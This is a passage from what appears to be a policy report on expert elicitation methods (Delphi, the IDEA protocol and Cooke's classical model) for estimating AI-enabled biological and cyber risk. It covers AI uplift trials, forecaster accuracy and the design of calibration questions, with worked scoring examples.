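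Saeri and colleagues set a stricter rule for their 272 AI experts. They counted answers on a five-point scale as consensus only if at least 90% were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. "Consensus" can mean different things in different reports, so governments should ask which rule was used.

Saeri and colleagues dropped consensus rules for the severity of each risk. Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, and the report gives the average distribution. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks by 2030 at 21% if nobody takes new measures, and at 12% with practical, cost-effective ones.

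The 21% estimate covers cyberattacks and autonomous weapons as well as biological risk. A catastrophe could be either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a very costly cyberattack would qualify. The experts rated only the risks they specialised in, and those specialisms may have attracted the people who worry most about them. After three rounds, the experts still disagreed sharply about the most extreme outcomes, and Saeri and colleagues write that Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements.

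### Panels of language models

A Delphi takes months of experts' time, so researchers have tried replacing the experts with AI. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave one language model five personas, each with different expertise, and had another instance of the model act as facilitator.

They tested accuracy on three cybersecurity benchmarks that record how often various AI agents succeed. They hid one agent's result, showed the panel the others, and asked it to predict the missing figure. The correlation between predicted and actual results was between 0.91 and 0.98 for the two leading models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. A panel that was always 20 points too high could still have a correlation of 1, but the average error was also small, at 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other results.

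These figures come from a single round of answers, so they show that language models can make good predictions of this kind, but not that the Delphi procedure helped. The task was also fairly easy in one respect, because the panel could see the results of many similar agents on the same benchmark. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlation fell below zero on two of the three benchmarks. A panel would have far less to work from on the repeat-trial question, because only one such laboratory trial exists. Lorenz and Fritz also tested nothing in biology.

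The simulated experts were worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Personas also provide much less variety than people do. In a comparison with a human study of ransomware, answers from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points per question before feedback and 0.5 after. Answers from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, so their agreement is no reason to be more confident in the answer.

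Lorenz and Fritz also compared the models with human panels. On a question about malware, GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one human panel on average, while two human panels differed by almost 17. For sea-level rise from melting ice sheets by 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about half the human median. These comparisons measure how closely models and people agree, and either could be wrong.

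The models were good at revealing a badly worded question. In the ransomware study, both simulated panels gave much lower ransom estimates than the human experts. The question listed both the share of victims who pay and the amount they pay, and the personas' written reasoning showed that most had multiplied the two. When Lorenz and Fritz stated which amount they wanted, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. A treaty panel could test its draft questions this way before sending them to human experts, without having to rely on the models' estimates.

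## The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) puts an open discussion between two rounds of private estimates. Hemming and Burgman recount in *Who to Trust?* that it grew out of work for the Australian government on biosecurity decisions. Political forecasters and defence buyers have since used it.

In a later use of the protocol, reviewers in the repliCATS project assess research papers, much as a treaty panel would. According to repliCATS's *Resources — SMART preprints*, each reviewer first studies a paper alone and judges the credibility of its central claim in several respects, giving lower and upper bounds for some questions. A panel could review each uplift study the same way before its experts turn to the repeat-trial question.

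### The four stages

Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe the procedure in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. After an opening meeting, each expert investigates the questions alone and sends the facilitator initial estimates. Experts may consult any source and anyone outside the group, but not one another. A treaty panel would have to tighten that rule, because it would let a government's nominee ask the foreign ministry for an estimate.

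The facilitator then sends everyone a chart of all the estimates, labelled with code names. The experts discuss the estimates to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and test each other's reasoning, but they do not have to reach agreement. The facilitator picks out answers that differ widely and asks what could make the true value as high or as low as those answers suggest.

Afterwards, each expert makes a second estimate in private. The analyst excludes anyone who dropped out after the first round, averages the remaining estimates, and reports the individual answers alongside the average. Experts usually have equal weight, though Hemming has shown how to use performance weights from Cooke's classical model instead.

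Like IDEA, many recent Delphi studies don't aim for consensus, so the main difference is that IDEA lets experts question one another directly. In a Delphi, an expert puzzled by a colleague's reasoning has to wait for the next summary. Hanea, McBride and colleagues, in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, mention a Delphi study of probability distributions that was considerably delayed, possibly because the experts could not talk to each other or to the facilitator.

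Open discussion has drawbacks. Experts may work out who holds which view, and a forceful speaker can sway the rest, although the private second estimate lets them resist. On a biological weapons panel, someone might also reveal hazardous detail, and a facilitator can't screen spoken remarks before others hear them, as they can with written comments.

### Asking for a quantity

Experts answer four questions about each quantity. For the repeat-trial question, they would be:

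1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible percentage of the AI group that would complete all three core tasks?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible percentage?
3. Realistically, what is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the range from your lowest to your highest value contains the true answer?

Experts give their bounds first because people who start with a best estimate tend to stay close to it. Thinking about the extremes first makes experts look for evidence that the answer could be unusually low or high. The words "realistically" and "plausible" discourage them from answering 0% and 100%, a range that is certain to contain the answer but is uninformative. The confidence scale starts at 50% because anyone less confident believes the answer probably lies outside their range.

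Since experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to rescale the ranges to a common level, usually 80% or 90%, before comparing them. Asking experts to choose the level may still reduce their overconfidence, as it did for participants in an earlier experiment that Hemming and colleagues cite.

The rescaling stretches or shrinks each side of the range in proportion:

- New lower end = best estimate − (best estimate − lowest value) × (target confidence ÷ stated confidence)
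- New upper end = best estimate + (highest value − best estimate) × (target confidence ÷ stated confidence)

Suppose the panel's statistician gives a best estimate of 12% and a range from 6% to 24%, with 70% confidence. The corresponding 90% range is:

- Lower end: 12 − (12 − 6) × 90/70 = 4.3%
- Upper end: 12 + (24 − 12) × 90/70 = 27.4%

If the formula gives an impossible value, such as a negative percentage, the analyst cuts the range off at the limit.

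The formula is easy to explain but rough. If the statistician's uncertainty were bell-shaped on each side of the best estimate, the 90% range would run from about 2.5% to 31%, so the formula would make the statistician look too sure. Hemming and colleagues use it mainly to make ranges comparable during the discussion, and tell experts to correct their range in the second round if the rescaled version doesn't match what they believe. A panel should require this check before publishing anyone's rescaled range.

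The standard format also leaves two points open. Experts may take "best estimate" to mean either the most likely value or the median. And an expert who is 70% confident in a range may think the answer is much more likely to lie above it than below it. To obtain 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, the organisers should define the best estimate as the median (the value that the answer is equally likely to lie above or below) and ask experts to leave equal chances above and below their range.

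### Averaging the ranges

The analyst normally averages the lower ends, the best estimates and the upper ends separately. In this invented example, two colleagues have joined the statistician:

| Expert | Lowest | Best | Highest | Confidence | Rescaled 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist who trains beginners | 3% | 5% | 9% | 90% | 3% to 9% |
| Statistician | 6% | 12% | 24% | 70% | 4.3% to 27.4% |
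| AI evaluator | 15% | 25% | 45% | 60% | 10% to 55% |
| Average | | 14% | | | 5.8% to 30.5% |

The virologist is 95% sure that the answer is no higher than 9%, and the AI evaluator is 95% sure that it is at least 10%. Averaging the ends of their ranges hides much of this disagreement. If the analyst instead averaged the three experts' full distributions, again assuming bell-shaped uncertainty on each side, the combined 90% range would be about 3.5% to 44%.

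Hemming and colleagues prefer to average the endpoints of the experts' intervals because experts understand the method and the analyst doesn't have to assume a shape for anyone's distribution. But they acknowledge that two large analyses of past elicitations found this performed poorly compared with combining fitted distributions. The experts on this panel may well divide into those who blame the novices' manual skills and those who blame the models' advice, so the panel should average the distributions.

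### Asking for a probability

For an event that either happens or doesn't, experts answer three questions. For example, an expert asked whether any team will publish a repeat of the Active Site trial by the end of 2027 would give the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best estimate. Experts don't rate their confidence separately, because a probability already expresses it.

The bounds are hard to interpret. If an expert puts the chance that a team will publish a repeat at "between 20% and 40%, probably 30%", and a team does publish one, nobody can tell whether the true probability was inside that range. Hanea and colleagues recognise this weakness. They ask for bounds mainly because thinking about them should improve the best estimate, and they score accuracy on the best estimates alone.

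### Does the discussion improve accuracy?

The largest set of results comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began in 2011. The IDEA groups had 150 participants in total, usually about ten to a group. Over four years, they answered 155 questions about political, economic and military events, such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before 1 April 2013.

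Hanea and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is twice the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 if the event happens and 2 × 0.7² = 0.98 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5.

About three-quarters of participants had better average scores after discussion than before. Hanea and colleagues plot the scores but don't report the average improvement. Participants who posted more comments and shared or read more sources were also more accurate, although this may only mean that diligent people both discuss more and forecast better.

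Participants also gave narrower ranges after discussion, indicating greater confidence. Hanea and colleagues found little sign that greater confidence went with greater accuracy, so a panel should not count narrower ranges alone as progress.

Talking can also make experts' errors more alike, which reduces the benefit of averaging. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*, an earlier analysis of geopolitical forecasts, found that the loss of independence was fairly small and that better group accuracy made up for it.

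In the Great Barrier Reef study, 76 participants in eight groups estimated 14 future quantities, such as water temperature and the number of starfish on a reef. The researchers could later check 13 of the answers. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* measures error on a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.31 is the worst possible score on a question. The median individual's error fell from 0.042 in the first round to 0.035 after discussion, and the median group average's error fell from 0.031 to 0.027.

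Averaging the first estimates therefore cut the error by about a quarter, and discussion cut the groups' error by about another eighth. Most of the benefit came from asking several people, which a panel could do without discussion.

Discussion also improved statistical accuracy. The median group's 80% ranges contained the true answer 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards, a gain of one question out of 13, without getting wider. Six of the eight groups became more accurate overall and two became less accurate. Participants typically changed only three of their 13 best estimates, so there was little sign that they were simply following one another.

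Discussion helped most when it exposed a mistake. Hemming and colleagues describe one group's estimates for the density of crown-of-thorns starfish. One member's high estimate pulled the group's average up to 10.16 starfish per two-minute survey, although everyone else expected no more than 0.5. After discussion, three members changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32, close to the true figure of 0.14. Elsewhere in the study's records, a participant withdrew an estimate of 60 as an error and replaced it with 0.6. An average with no discussion would have been useless, though a Delphi median would have been less sensitive to such an outlier.

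Neither the tournament nor the reef study had a control group that estimated twice without discussion. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from having a second chance to think, or from seeing a chart of the other estimates, rather than from the discussion.

### SaferAI's cyberattack pilot

In 2025, SaferAI tried the protocol on a question about AI misuse. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked how AI would change a criminal group's chance of creating and using malware against a large company. They told the experts that the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study.

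The experts then considered five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 cybersecurity challenges. The easiest of the five had taken the fastest human team 7 minutes, and the hardest had taken five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that task were the hardest one their AI model could solve, as in SaferAI's general method.

The estimates rose from the 25% baseline to between 30% and 35% for the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and to between 40% and 65% for a model that could solve essentially the whole benchmark. The experts tied their estimates to benchmark results, so readers can look up a new estimate when a better model appears, but only until models solve every task.

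These figures come from very few people. SaferAI invited twenty experts and eleven accepted. Two of them could not attend and two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues then excluded two who had misread the question, leaving five for the harder tasks.

The experts worked in two groups, which came to different conclusions. On the second-hardest task, the three remaining members of one group gave final estimates of 55%, 60% and 60%. They thought many criminals lack technical skill and would benefit greatly from such a model. The two remaining members of the other group both answered 33%, reasoning that real attacks are messier than isolated puzzles and that few people know how to use a model well.

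After discussing that task, the members of each group agreed more closely with each other, but the gap between the two groups' averages grew from about 18 percentage points to about 25. One person caused most of that increase by moving from 40% to 55%, so it could easily be chance. Still, if either group had been the whole panel, its report would have shown close agreement on a number that the other group rejected. A treaty panel with ten experts could split them into two groups for the first discussion and then bring them together to compare reasons.

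The experts had only 15 minutes for each task: seven and a half to read and estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. That was evidently too little to reveal every misunderstanding, since the organisers confirmed the two misreadings only after the workshop. Participants also asked whether "can solve" meant once or every time, how strong the company's defences were, and how long the criminals had. Several experts seem to have answered under different assumptions.

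A treaty panel shouldn't exclude people after seeing their estimates, so it would need to test everyone's understanding before the first round. For the repeat-trial question, the organisers could ask, "If 10 of 77 novices finish two core tasks and another 4 finish all three, what is the result?" They would need to explain the question again to anyone who doesn't answer 4 out of 77, or 5.2%.

Some participants felt drawn to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Organisers can avoid this by giving each expert the tasks in a different order. The 25% baseline given to the experts may also have influenced their answers. For the easiest task, all seven final estimates in the published data lay between 25.5% and 30%. That may be a fair judgment of how little such a model would help, but the estimates might have varied more without the baseline. The experts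 also gave single probabilities without bounds.

Hemming and colleagues would hold back all background information, not just other people's forecasts, until after the first estimates. That is too strict for a panel whose task is to weigh studies. But a baseline can be either data or a forecast, and only data belong in the evidence file from the start. The 5 successes among the 76 novices without AI are data, whereas SaferAI's 25% was an opinion.

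### Running it across countries

The reef study shows that an international group can use the protocol without meeting in person. The organisers used a conference call, email and PDF forms, and collected both rounds of responses in five weeks. Participants sent their comments to the facilitator, who circulated them daily for ten days.

Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation, then two to six weeks to elicit answers to up to 30 questions. Even the slowest schedule would take less than six months, so a panel could fit an elicitation into an annual report. The experts' time need not cost much. SaferAI offered $200 for a two-hour workshop. At that rate, ten experts working 20 hours each would cost $20,000, plus the cost of staff, translation and security screening.

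Those figures understate the effort of recruitment. The reef organisers invited 305 people, of whom 76 answered the first round and 58 the second. Getting ten complete sets of answers would take 53 invitations at that rate, or 40 at SaferAI's rate of five from twenty. People formally appointed by a treaty body would presumably be more likely to complete their answers.

Written discussion makes security screening easier, lets experts take part from any time zone, and gives translators time to work. But busy people reply late or not at all, and some arguments never reach a conclusion. Participants usually engage more in workshops and are more willing to accept the result, which would matter to a body that adopts its reports by consensus.

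The best arrangement for a treaty panel would combine remote and in-person work. Experts would send their first estimates from home, then meet in Geneva for two days, with interpreters, to discuss the repeat-trial question and others that involve no hazardous detail. They would discuss the few sensitive questions only in writing. After the meeting, each expert would have a few days to reread the evidence and make the second estimates alone.

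## Calibration questions for AI and biology

Burgman and colleagues' workshops showed that reputation is a weak guide to accuracy, so a panel has to test its experts to learn whose estimates to rely on. In *Elicitation in the Classical Model*, Quigley, Colson and colleagues (2018) take the calibration questions for such a test from the experts' own field.

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, point out that organisers can use calibration questions to score the group's combined estimate as well as each expert's. A panel that plans to weight everyone equally would still learn whether it can trust its average.

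### What makes a good question

Experts should be able to estimate the answer to a calibration question without already knowing it. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food poisoning. Inspectors tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef in 2016, and the study's organisers asked 48 experts how many contained Salmonella. Hardly anyone would remember that number, but a food-safety scientist can estimate it from what they know about contamination in meat. The answer was 200, or 1.8%, and the experts' best guesses averaged 533.

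A general-knowledge question, such as one about the population of Venice, would not work for calibration. Colson and Cooke report that experts answer such questions no better than other people do, and that their scores on them do not predict how well they judge questions in their own field.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, rank calibration questions by subject and timing:

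| | Prediction | Question about the past |
|---|---|---|
| Same field as the target question | Most desirable | Reasonably desirable |
| Adjacent field | Reasonably desirable | Last resort |

A prediction here is a question whose answer comes out after the experts have replied, even if the question is about earlier events. In one elicitation about the Great Lakes, nine experts estimated 13 figures for 2006, such as the weight of the commercial fish catch, which US agencies published only later. Nobody can look up the answer to a prediction, and experts may not be able to tell it apart from a target question. Questions about the past require existing data that the experts have not seen, such as confidential reports on disease outbreaks.

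Adjacent questions are useful when the target is too new for any data. Hanea and Nane describe a study of a parasite that had recently reached a new species of oyster. The organisers asked about the same parasite in another oyster species, and about a related parasite in the same species. The repeat-trial question is similar because it combines novices with the models of late 2026. A panel can ask about each separately.

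The answer should also be a measurable quantity in the same format as the target, because being good at one kind of estimate does not guarantee being good at another. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which people who gave better quantiles tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. They also advise against mixing yes-or-no questions with questions about quantities in Cooke's model, so "Will anyone repeat the trial by the end of 2027?" should not be in the same set as a question about percentages.

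Quantiles are also hard to give for small counts. Suppose the organisers ask how many of ten biologists will write a complete protocol, and an expert's best guess is one. The only lower count is zero, but a 5% quantile of zero would imply a 1 in 20 chance of a negative count. Asking for percentages in larger groups mostly avoids this problem.

### How many questions

The original guidance for Cooke's model was to use eight to ten calibration questions. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, experts answered between 7 and 17, and most studies used ten. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 if there are no more than 35 target questions and the experts meet for at least a day. They say this advice comes from experience rather than experiments.

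Ten questions can expose a very overconfident expert. If an expert's 90% ranges do contain the truth 90% of the time, there is only a 7% chance that three or more of ten answers fall outside them, and about a 1% chance that four or more do. Milder overconfidence is easy to miss. An expert whose "90%" ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of missing no more than two answers in ten, and so of appearing well calibrated.

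Ranking good experts takes far more data than any panel will have. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. A panel should therefore use its test to find experts whose ranges are badly wrong, and give little weight to small differences among the rest.

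### The survey on the Active Site trial

Parry and colleagues' survey shows what such a test might look like for AI and biology. Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, while its laboratory trial was still under way. Parry and colleagues then asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what percentage of novices in each group of the trial would complete all three core tasks. These predictions were in the same field as the panel's target, which makes them the most desirable kind.

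| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | Between 8% and 30% | Between 16% and 40% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off. Their median forecast for the AI group amounts to 31 successes among 77 novices, but only four succeeded. The superforecasters' forecast for the same group amounts to 12. For the internet-only group, the superforecasters expected about six successes, and there were five.

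Perhaps people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it is to learn. Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may have helped more than knowledge of the subject, but they decline to draw a firm conclusion from one noisy result. None of the differences they tested between groups was statistically significant. The closest was between the virologists and everyone else in forecasts for the AI group, with a p-value of 0.065, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Comparing the superforecasters with the two expert groups combined gave p-values of 0.239 for the group with AI and 0.727 for the group without it.

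Parry and colleagues also drew repeated random samples from their respondents to see whether the order of the three groups would hold, and it did in more than 75% of the samples. They call the order robust, which seems too strong if it could change in almost a quarter of the samples.

The forecasters' ranking also depends on which prediction we score. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the novices' success rate, while the virologists' imply that it would raise the rate by a third. In fact the rate was about a fifth lower with AI. The virologists were the worst at predicting the success rates with and without AI, but they came closest on the ratio between the two, which is what an uplift study is meant to measure. Comparing group medians is crude, since the typical virologist may have had a different ratio in mind. Still, a panel concerned with uplift should test its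 experts on the difference AI makes as well as on success rates.

Once the trial was over, Parry and colleagues could score 12 of their questions, using a rule that rewards forecasts for being both accurate and informative. They then looked at the top fifth of the forecasters, a cutoff they acknowledge is arbitrary. These 15 people were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists among them.

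### From trial results to attacks

The survey's most important result for a panel is that forecasters who predicted the trial's outcome well still disagreed widely about the risk of an outbreak. Before they knew how the trial had gone, the forecasters also estimated the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate. The median was 0.3% for the whole group and 0.18% for the 15 who were most accurate about the trial. The gap between these medians is tiny compared with the disagreement within either group. Among the 15, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than seventyfold difference.

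Few forecasters changed their estimates much after learning the trial's results. Of the 65 who answered again three months later, 26 lowered their outbreak estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This response is reasonable because the trial measured only one part of the risk.

A larger study found much the same. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and subject experts on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the first 38 questions with known answers. The correlations between accuracy on those questions and estimates of risk by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was significant.

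In both studies, accuracy on short-term questions was not associated with higher or lower estimates of the long-term danger. This does not show that accurate forecasters are no better than others at judging attacks, because nobody can yet check the estimates of attacks. Cooke's model assumes that performance on the calibration questions predicts performance on the target questions. This is plausible for the repeat-trial question, since it and the calibration questions both concern novices, models and laboratory work. For attacks, the assumption has little support. The best argument for it is that statistical accuracy depends partly on a habit of admitting what one doesn't know, and experts might keep that habit when judging attacks, even if their knowledge doesn't extend that far.

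A panel should therefore use calibration scores, if at all, only for questions like the ones it tested. It could weight experts by their scores when combining answers to the repeat-trial question, but weight them equally when estimating the chance of an attack. It should not tell governments that its attack estimate comes from "proven" experts, because those experts were tested on different kinds of questions.

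The tournament also showed how much the choice of questions affects which forecasters look accurate. In the Active Site survey, superforecasters overestimated AI's help to novices less than the experts did, but in the tournament they underestimated AI progress more. On four AI benchmarks, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while the subject experts gave 24.6%. Calibration questions only about novices in laboratories might therefore reward scepticism about AI, and questions only about benchmarks might reward enthusiasm. The set needs both kinds, and the panel should approve it before anyone answers.

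### Eight candidate questions

The answer to each question below is a number that a named organisation could supply, and none of the questions requires anyone to describe a hazardous procedure. Experts would give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, as they do for the repeat-trial question.

| Question | Type | Would the experts already know? | How close is it to the repeat trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a laboratory uplift trial that has ended but not reported, how many more novices per 100 completed the main task with AI than without it? | Same field, prediction | No, if the researchers keep the result sealed | Very close |
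| What percentage of Active Site's participants from outside science and engineering succeeded at growing cells? | Same field, past | No, if Active Site has not published this breakdown | Close, but with older models |
| If graders put the questions that novices asked in 2025 about choosing materials to a model released next year, what percentage of its answers will be correct? | Same field, prediction | No | Close for advice, but omits practical skill |
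| What share of the grading criteria will the next OpenAI model meet on LabBench? | Adjacent field, prediction | No | Moderate, since the model works alone |
| What will the next OpenAI model score on BioBasicsBench? | Adjacent field, prediction | No, except for OpenAI's staff and testers | Moderate, for the same reason |
| What will 20 biology graduates without AI score, on average, on 50 newly written questions about routine laboratory work? | Adjacent field, prediction | No | Moderate, since it tests knowledge only |
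| What percentage of first-year students at a named university will pass a practical test in growing cells at the first attempt? | Adjacent field, prediction | No, except perhaps for their teachers | Close for practical skill, but without AI |
| How many terrorism arrests will EU countries report to Europol for 2026? | Adjacent field, prediction | No, until Europol publishes | Remote, but relevant to the number of attackers |

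The unpublished trial is the best of these because it directly tests how well experts judge uplift. It is also the hardest to get, because few laboratory trials exist and a repeat of Active Site's trial is what the elicitation is trying to predict.

The question about novices' old prompts is the most relevant to the main dispute over the Active Site result. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices, so an expert's estimate would show how reliable that expert expects the next models to be. Grading the models' answers needs no laboratory and could take weeks instead of a year. The panel would receive only the percentage.

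The subgroup question follows Colson and Cooke's suggestion to draw calibration questions from unusual breakdowns of existing data. About 62% of all participants grew cells, and Hong and colleagues report that 18% of all participants came from the humanities or other fields outside science and engineering. An expert who knows both figures still has to judge how much a scientific education helps. The subgroup has only about 28 people, so chance could move the answer by several percentage points either way, and the expert's range should allow for that.

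Future scores on LabBench could easily surprise experts. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents records from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked each agent to choose the next experiment. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. Each ran only once per task, and the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra was 34% to 48%, so the next model could score a few points higher or lower by chance. BioBasicsBench, which OpenAI introduced in November, has 100 tasks and should be less noisy if it uses the same method for each model. But OpenAI wrote the test and decides when to publish a score.

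Questions about human scores are a useful check on experts who know more about AI than about people. The panel could pay for the test of biology graduates itself, so that it wouldn't depend on anyone's unpublished data. The question about students serves the same purpose, and several universities could each provide one. Unlike the trial's novices, students have teachers to help them, so an expert can expect many students to pass without expecting the same of the novices.

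Experts' answers to the question about arrests are a poor guide to how well they will predict the result of the repeat trial, so a panel that asks only about laboratory work should leave that question out. A panel that also wants estimates of how many people might attempt an attack should include it, although it is weak even for that purpose because most people arrested for terrorism have no connection to biology. A question about biological plots would be more relevant, but there would be too few plots to ask experts for quantiles.

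The panel could reach 15 questions because some of the eight sources can supply more than one. Four of them might supply ten questions, one for each of four universities, two subgroups, two sets of novices' prompts, and two groups of graduates with different training. One question from each of the other four sources would make 14, and a second unpublished trial would make 15. If that trial does not exist, a fifth university could supply the last question.

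### Answers already in print

The published results of the Active Site trial can no longer be used to test anyone who follows the field. They are also in the evidence file, and Hanea and Nane warn that background reading must not contain the answers to calibration questions. The organisers would have to check every page of the file, and anything the witnesses plan to present, for those answers.

Experts may be able to find the answers to calibration questions, since unpublished answers can leak and obscure published ones can be looked up. The IDEA protocol lets experts consult any source between rounds, so a question about the past would be useless if its answer were online. Hanea and Nane recommend that experts answer such questions live with the facilitator, and a video call is enough. Experts can make predictions unsupervised. The advising expert will already have seen the questions, so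 the organisers should recruit that person before filling the ten seats.

### Models that change within months

METR notes that four new frontier models appeared while the Active Site trial was running. According to Active Site, participants with AI access received two of them during the 39-day study, GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. In a question about the trial, "current models" would have referred to different models by the time the results were available.

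Each calibration question should therefore name the model, or give a rule for choosing it, and set a date by which the answer must be available. If OpenAI releases nothing before that date, the organisers drop the question for everyone. They should also prepare a few spare questions, because a panel that reports every year cannot wait for a late benchmark.

An expert's calibration score also becomes less informative over time. An expert may have judged the models of 2025 well by distrusting them, and the same distrust could be a mistake in 2027. The panel should therefore write a new set of questions each year. This would be easier if METR's proposal for laboratory trials about twice a year were adopted, since each trial would answer questions that experts had already considered. The repeat-trial question would become a calibration question once somebody ran the trial, and a panel with stable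 membership would slowly build a record on the subject it cares about most.

### Many questions from one trial

A single trial can produce many calibration questions. Active Site measured success at five tasks and at the core set in two groups, which gives 12 percentages. Anyone who overrates novices will tend to guess too high on all 12, even though the reported rates range from 82% for handling small volumes of liquid with AI to 5% for the core set with AI.

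If an expert's errors on 12 questions have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the 12 questions provide about as much information about the expert's average error as two independent questions would. The scores in Parry and colleagues' survey have this weakness because all 12 questions were about one trial. Cooke's model can correct for this, but the correction cannot supply the missing information. It is better to draw questions from many sources, with no more than two from any one trial. Errors on the two AI benchmarks are also correlated, because an expert who underestimates the next model will probably guess too low on both.

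### Data that developers hold

AI developers test models before release and have the best unpublished results. Anthropic has run several trials in which biologists write protocols with and without AI. The next result in that series would make a good calibration question about skilled people, whom the Active Site trial did not cover.

A developer that chose which results to offer could influence the test. If it offered only trials in which its model had helped very little, experts who doubt that AI helps would score higher. To prevent this, the panel should agree on the question before the trial ends, and the developer should promise to hand over the result whatever it is. The facilitator would keep the result sealed until every expert had answered. Having developers' staff serve as witnesses rather than panel members, as recommended earlier, also helps, because nobody taking the test would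 work for the company that knows the answer.

Some governments may still distrust a test built on a company's private data. An independent laboratory trial just to test the experts would cost too much, since the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR. Universities and government institutes that evaluate AI could supply answers to other questions more cheaply. A panel could include one or two questions from developers and score the experts with and without them, so that any government could see whether the developers' data had changed an expert's standing.

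## Cooke's classical model

The classical model gives exact rules for turning experts' answers to the calibration questions into weights. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed it in the late 1980s and named it after classical statistics because it treats each expert as a hypothesis that the data can reject. European and American nuclear regulators used it in the 1990s, and scientists on Montserrat used it throughout a long volcanic eruption.

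### The accuracy score

For each calibration question, an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. These divide the possible answers into four bins: below the 5% quantile, between the 5% and 50% quantiles, between the 50% and 95% quantiles, and above the 95% quantile. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answers will fall into these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time in the long run.

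The analyst counts how many true answers fell into each bin and divides by the number of questions, N, to get four shares, s₁ to s₄. A quantity called relative information measures how far these shares are from the expected ones:

I = s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)

An empty bin contributes zero. I is zero if the shares match perfectly, and it grows as they diverge. The analyst then calculates 2N × I. For an expert whose probabilities are right, this number approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The accuracy score is a p-value, the chance that such an expert would get a result at least this bad through luck alone. It is near 1 when the shares match closely and near 0 when luck alone would rarely produce so large a mismatch.

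Suppose three invented experts answer ten calibration questions. The information scores in the table are also invented.

| Expert | Answers in each bin | 2N × I | Accuracy score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 79% |
| B | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.0018 | 2.0 | 0.0036 | 0% |
| C | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.22 | 21% |

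For A, each outer bin contributes 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.069 and each inner bin contributes 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.047. That makes I about 0.044, and multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. A's accuracy score of 0.83 is the highest possible on ten questions, because a perfect match would require half an answer in each outer bin.

Six of the ten answers fell outside B's 90% ranges, which would almost never happen to an accurate expert. None fell outside C's ranges. C may be too cautious, but an accurate expert would also have no misses in ten about 35% of the time, so C's score is only moderately lower.

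An expert's score on ten questions still depends a lot on luck. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, simulated an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. On ten questions, this expert has a 54% chance of scoring below 0.05 and a 14% chance of outscoring someone who is perfectly accurate. On five questions, those chances are 36% and 24%.

### The information score

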